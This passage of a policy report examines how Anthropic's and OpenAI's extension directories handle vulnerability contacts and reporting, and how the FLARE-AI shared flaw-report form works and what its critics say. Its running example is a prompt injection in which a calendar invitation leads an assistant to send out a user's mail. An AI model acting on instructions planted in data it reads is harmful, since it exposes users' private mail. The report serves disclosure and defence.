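In an early version of its directory terms, Anthropic required developers of MCP servers to maintain security standards but did not mention vulnerability reports. In a later version, it also required them to have a way to receive such reports from Anthropic and third parties, and to investigate them with reasonable care. This duty remains in the current terms, which also cover skills and plugins.

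Anthropic changed its directory policy in a similar way. It used to require developers to provide verified contact details for users with "product concerns", and now requires them for users with "product or security concerns". This fills a gap left in February 2025, when Anthropic referred people reporting vulnerabilities to other companies' procedures, even though an extension developer might not have had any.

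Someone reporting a vulnerability can usually see a contact for the developer. Under Anthropic's November 2026 instructions for submitting connectors (remote MCP servers), the public listing includes a support contact. Developers also give Anthropic a primary contact for news about the review, but the listing does not include it. If the public address stops working, Anthropic may be the only outsider with another way to reach the developer.

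Anthropic doesn't explain who verifies the contact details or how. It also doesn't ask for a dedicated security address, so a general support inbox would meet the requirement. Developers must "respond to security issues promptly" and fix problems within "reasonable timeframes", but Anthropic doesn't specify a number of days.

Anthropic has also changed how it reviews submissions. Its answers for partners from around April 2026 described a single review process for everyone. By November it was scanning submissions automatically and listing most of them as "Community" connectors, with a person reviewing only some. This probably gets small developers listed faster, but it means that Anthropic staff may not have looked at a developer's contact details.

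Anthropic could check most of this automatically by emailing a code to the support address, asking the developer to enter it in the submission portal, and repeating the test every few months. That would show that somebody still reads the inbox, but not that they would understand a vulnerability report.

Anthropic says it continually reviews listed software, but its terms do not oblige it to monitor anything. It may remove an extension at any time and for any reason, including security concerns and user complaints. A developer who ignores reports therefore risks having the extension removed, although removal is not automatic.

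These rules apply only to software in Anthropic's directories. Users can also connect Claude to a server by pasting in its address, and that server's developer may never have agreed to any of Anthropic's terms. The same is true of the developers of most MCP servers and skills in independent registries.

### What OpenAI asks of developers

OpenAI again uses the word "plugin", now for a package of MCP connections, skills or both. It has focused on establishing who the developer is. Its *Plugin guidelines* require every plugin to come from a person or organisation whose identity OpenAI has verified. The developer must also give users a customer support contact and keep it up to date.

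According to OpenAI's *Submit plugins*, an earlier 2026 version of its instructions, reviewers compare the verified identity with the name, website, support contact and policies in the public listing, and may reject a plugin if these don't match. Developers who submit an MCP server must prove they control its domain by placing a code there. These checks would have caught many of the problems in the 2023 store, such as legal links that led to another company's page.

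The manifest has also grown since 2023. The sample in OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, from November 2026, has the author's name, email address and website, and separate links for support, privacy and terms of service. OpenAI requires the public links to work and to identify the same publisher as the submission. As in 2023, the sample contains dummy addresses that the developer has to replace, but a dummy link should now fail the check.

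None of these fields is a security contact. OpenAI describes the support contact as a place where users can get help, and sets no deadline for answering vulnerability reports.

After publication, OpenAI scans each plugin's MCP server every day. If a developer changes a tool's description, OpenAI can hold the change back and keep using the approved version. This partly addresses the old problem of extensions that change after approval. But a mistake in the server's code may not change any description. OpenAI also doesn't mention rechecking contact details, so a server could keep passing the scans after its developer has stopped reading email.

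OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), dated 17 December, contain a reporting rule that Anthropic's directory terms lack. Developers who discover a vulnerability in the interface that ChatGPT connects to must promptly tell OpenAI and provide details. If a reporter warned only the developer of the calendar extension, the warning should still reach OpenAI, which could disable the extension until the developer fixed it. The terms cover apps that connect to an outside interface, so the rule may not apply to a plugin containing only skills.

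However, developers have a reason not to report vulnerabilities in their own apps. The same terms prohibit apps that pose a security vulnerability, so a developer who reports one is admitting to breaking them, and OpenAI may remove the app at any time. The developer can appeal, but a small business might not want to risk removal. OpenAI could reduce this worry by promising to restore an app once its developer has fixed the vulnerability they reported.

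OpenAI also does not promise in the terms to pass reports on to developers. When Yan and colleagues reported vulnerable plugins to OpenAI, it did not pass the reports on.

A developer who lists an extension in both stores has to accept a stranger's vulnerability report under Anthropic's terms and then tell OpenAI about it under OpenAI's. Anthropic's directory terms don't require the developer to tell Anthropic, so OpenAI might hear of the vulnerability first.

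| Requirement | Can a reporter see the contact? | Does the store recheck it? | What happens if the developer doesn't answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: contact for product or security concerns | Yes, in the connector listing | Ongoing reviews, with no stated test of the contact | Anthropic may remove the extension |
| Anthropic: a way to receive vulnerability reports | Not necessarily, since it need not be the support contact | As above | As above |
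| OpenAI: customer support contact | Yes, in the listing | The developer must keep it current, and the daily scans cover tools | OpenAI may remove the plugin, but no rule requires an answer to a reporter |
| OpenAI: verified identity | The publisher's name | No stated recheck | Does not apply |

There is no public sign that either company has enforced these duties. The rules mention no case of a developer losing a listing for ignoring a vulnerability report, and they give no count of removals. This is weak evidence that the companies never remove extensions for this reason, since they may do so without announcing it. But the rules state no procedure for a reporter who gets no reply to ask the store to step in, which makes enforcement less likely.

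### Where the shared form came from

Even a store with perfect contact details could connect a reporter with only some of the people involved in the invented calendar case. FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an attempt to let a reporter write one report for all the organisations that need it.

Its creators had worked towards it for about two years. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, write that the group began by arguing that people who test AI systems in good faith should have legal protection and that coordinated disclosure should cover safety problems as well as security ones. The group then tested its ideas with hundreds of participants at DEF CON, a large hacker conference.

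The DEF CON trial addressed two difficulties that have since recurred with assistants. Longpre and colleagues write that participants received a statement of what the model was supposed to do and had to support their reports with valid statistics. An independent panel settled disputes. A similar panel might have helped when Anthropic and OX Security disagreed over whether MCP's start-up command was a vulnerability, but Longpre and colleagues describe no equivalent for FLARE-AI.

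Participants at a 2024 workshop called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes for AI and better ways of sharing what people found, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Longpre and other researchers published a proposal in 2025. MIT News, quoting a WIRED article, lists its three main measures: a standard report, support from large AI companies for outside researchers who disclose flaws, and a system for sharing flaws between companies. The researchers also wanted the companies to give outsiders permission to test their models.

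FLARE-AI provides the standard report and the beginnings of the sharing system, but companies or legislators have to grant the permission.

### What was wrong with the existing forms

Before designing the form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Nine of the experts worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 14 were academics. None of the organisations was a small extension developer.

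The researchers found five problems with the reporting systems. Many AI researchers did not know the systems existed, or couldn't tell whether they could stay anonymous and publish later. The systems accepted different kinds of flaws and classified them in incompatible ways. They asked for different information, and often didn't ask for details that staff needed to reproduce the flaw. They shared few reports with other affected companies. Few gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, where a reporter may break the law by keeping or sending the evidence.

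Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations, and nine offered a route to publication. The forms varied greatly in length.

| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | OpenAI's |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Anthropic's |
| Google's AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 | Google's |
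| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Any |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | Any |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | Any |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Any |

Someone who reported the calendar case to Anthropic, CERT/CC and MITRE would have had to fill in at least 33 fields, and up to 102 to complete everything. With FLARE-AI, they would have filled in between six and 30. FLARE-AI's website also has a guide to reporting channels, covering 15 systems, but such guides can quickly go out of date. For example, Anthropic has since closed the unpaid programme behind its form in the survey.

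People who report flaws asked for fewer questions on the new form because they thought a long form would put people off, but recipients asked for more detail because they have to reproduce the flaws. Longpre and colleagues settled on a few required questions, plus optional ones that appear only when an earlier answer makes them relevant. They tested early versions by having security researchers file reports about real flaws the researchers had already found.

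### The calendar case on the form

Suppose a researcher finds through testing that a stranger's calendar invitation can make an assistant send out a user's mail. FLARE-AI has eight steps, beginning with three yes-or-no questions. The researcher would answer that the flaw has not yet caused harm, that someone with bad intentions could use it, and that it does not involve child sexual abuse material. These answers should make it a vulnerability report. If an attacker had already stolen someone's mail this way, it would be a security incident.

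Next, the researcher names the affected system and can add contact details. This step suits a flaw in a single model better than one that involves several companies. The published example of a finished report lists a model as the affected system, with its developer and version. The researcher can choose the assistant but would probably have to use the description to explain the roles of the two extensions.

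The later steps cover the impact and how an attacker would exploit the flaw. In this example, the researcher would record a loss of privacy and explain that the attacker needs only to send an invitation. Optional fields cover the steps to reproduce the flaw, the session in which it occurred and supporting statistics. Statistics are useful for prompt injection, which may work only some of the time. The form also has a question about whether and when the researcher plans to publish. Of the 12 surveyed systems, only CERT/CC's and Google's included a question about publication.

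Finally, the researcher downloads the report and chooses who should get it. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the answers, in this case probably the assistant's operator and CERT/CC. Its main advantage over the companies' own forms is that if the same invitation also works on two rival assistants, the researcher can add their operators without writing anything new.

The extension developers are harder to include. Longpre and colleagues list AI developers, security agencies, coordinators and incident databases as recipients, but not extension developers or stores. The researcher would have to find addresses for the developers of the calendar and mail extensions and send them the downloaded file. The report's description contains most of what a developer needs, though a machine-readable file may puzzle a hobbyist.

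CERT/CC could fill this gap if it took the case. FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating vulnerability reports. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon said that people who report a flaw in one system don't usually look for the same weakness in other companies' products. CERT/CC's analysts can look for it and issue a CVE, though they might decline a case about a calendar extension with few users.

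### Whether anyone is using it

The FLARE-AI website was live but still a demonstration when Zhu and colleagues announced it on 1 July 2026. Anyone could fill in the form, download a report and see a list of suggested recipients. The site delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, and Zhu and colleagues were still working on connecting it to the rest. Carnegie Mellon names CERT/CC as one of the connected recipients.

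Several companies that helped design the form, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could later accept reports through it, but their advice alone doesn't mean that they do. Zhu and colleagues gave no figures for reports filed or flaws fixed. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up repairs. They also postpone extending the system to flaws that spread through a supply chain, as many assistant vulnerabilities do, for instance from one company's interface to the products that depend on it.

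Small developers may be slow to join FLARE-AI. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that large organisations can more easily afford to connect their systems to it. The extension stores could help, since they already collect developers' contact details. If OpenAI and Anthropic published a security contact for each extension in a standard format, FLARE-AI could look it up and send reports there, so a developer would need only an email address to receive them.

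### Objections to a shared form

Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, quotes Rumman Chowdhury, the founder of Humane Intelligence PBC, who thinks FLARE-AI could be useful but warns of a flood of reports, many of them not serious. She also thinks such schemes need the backing of credible organisations. CERT/CC's involvement partly meets that need.

According to Zhu and colleagues, a researcher who wants to warn a dozen organisations may now spend a day or more on forms. FLARE-AI could save most of that time, but if each recipient needs two hours to check the report, one submission creates 24 hours of work. That work is worthwhile if all 12 have the flaw, but most of it is wasted if only one does. People can also use AI tools to fill in the six compulsory fields in seconds, and curl's maintainers have already received many invalid AI-generated reports.

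Security researchers consulted on the form worried about duplicates, because several people may report the same flaw with slightly different prompts. They suggested comparing the meaning of reports rather than their exact wording. This would help most if recipients shared the results, so that they did not each have to sort the same reports.

Leaks are another concern, because a central store of unfixed vulnerabilities would be an obvious target for attackers. Longpre and colleagues recognise this risk and designed FLARE-AI to work without such a store. It can produce a report without storing it on a server, and the reporter decides where to send it. They also propose giving incident databases only the public information and reserving the technical details for the companies that need them.

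This protects FLARE-AI better than it protects the report, because every recipient keeps a copy that could leak. If each of 12 recipients independently had a 2 per cent chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22 per cent (1 − 0.98¹²). A reporter with a serious vulnerability and no evidence that it affects other products would do better to start with the operator and a coordinator.

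Sending a report to several organisations can also conflict with one organisation's rules. Anthropic, for example, has a confidentiality rule, so a reporter would be safer asking its permission before also sending the calendar report to CERT/CC.

The form doesn't protect reporters from legal action either. Longpre and colleagues say so and consider safe harbour essential. They changed the label "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" after someone they consulted pointed out that an answer could look like an admission of wrongdoing by the reporter. Reporters can also stay anonymous, though they then can't answer questions or agree on a publication date.

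### Government schemes and legal duties

According to Knight, Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced a bill in the US Congress in June 2026, after consulting members of the FLARE-AI group. The bill would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and to maintain a central database of them. A government database would have more authority than a research project, but it would also give attackers a single target, which FLARE-AI avoids.

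Two other schemes appeared in the same summer. The US government announced Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government had promised too much, but that the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to fix first. In August, Antipov (2026) reported in *Linux Foundation представила SAFE* that the Linux Foundation had proposed SAFE, a platform for sharing AI incidents and near misses. If these schemes don't exchange reports with FLARE-AI, reporters could have even more forms to choose from.

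Some laws already require companies to have a disclosure process. Longpre and colleagues write that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt coordinated disclosure, and that the EU's NIS 2 Directive requires the same of operators of critical infrastructure. In the United States, civilian federal agencies and the government's IT contractors must have disclosure policies.

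How the Cyber Resilience Act affects assistants depends on who counts as a manufacturer under it. The operator of a hosted assistant, a company selling an extension and a volunteer giving away an MCP server are in very different positions, and Longpre and colleagues do not discuss how the Act applies to each. Using FLARE-AI would not by itself satisfy reporting duties under the Act, because its creators built it to coordinate reports, not to file them with regulators. A legal duty could, however, apply to developers who have never submitted anything to a store and whom neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can bind by contract.
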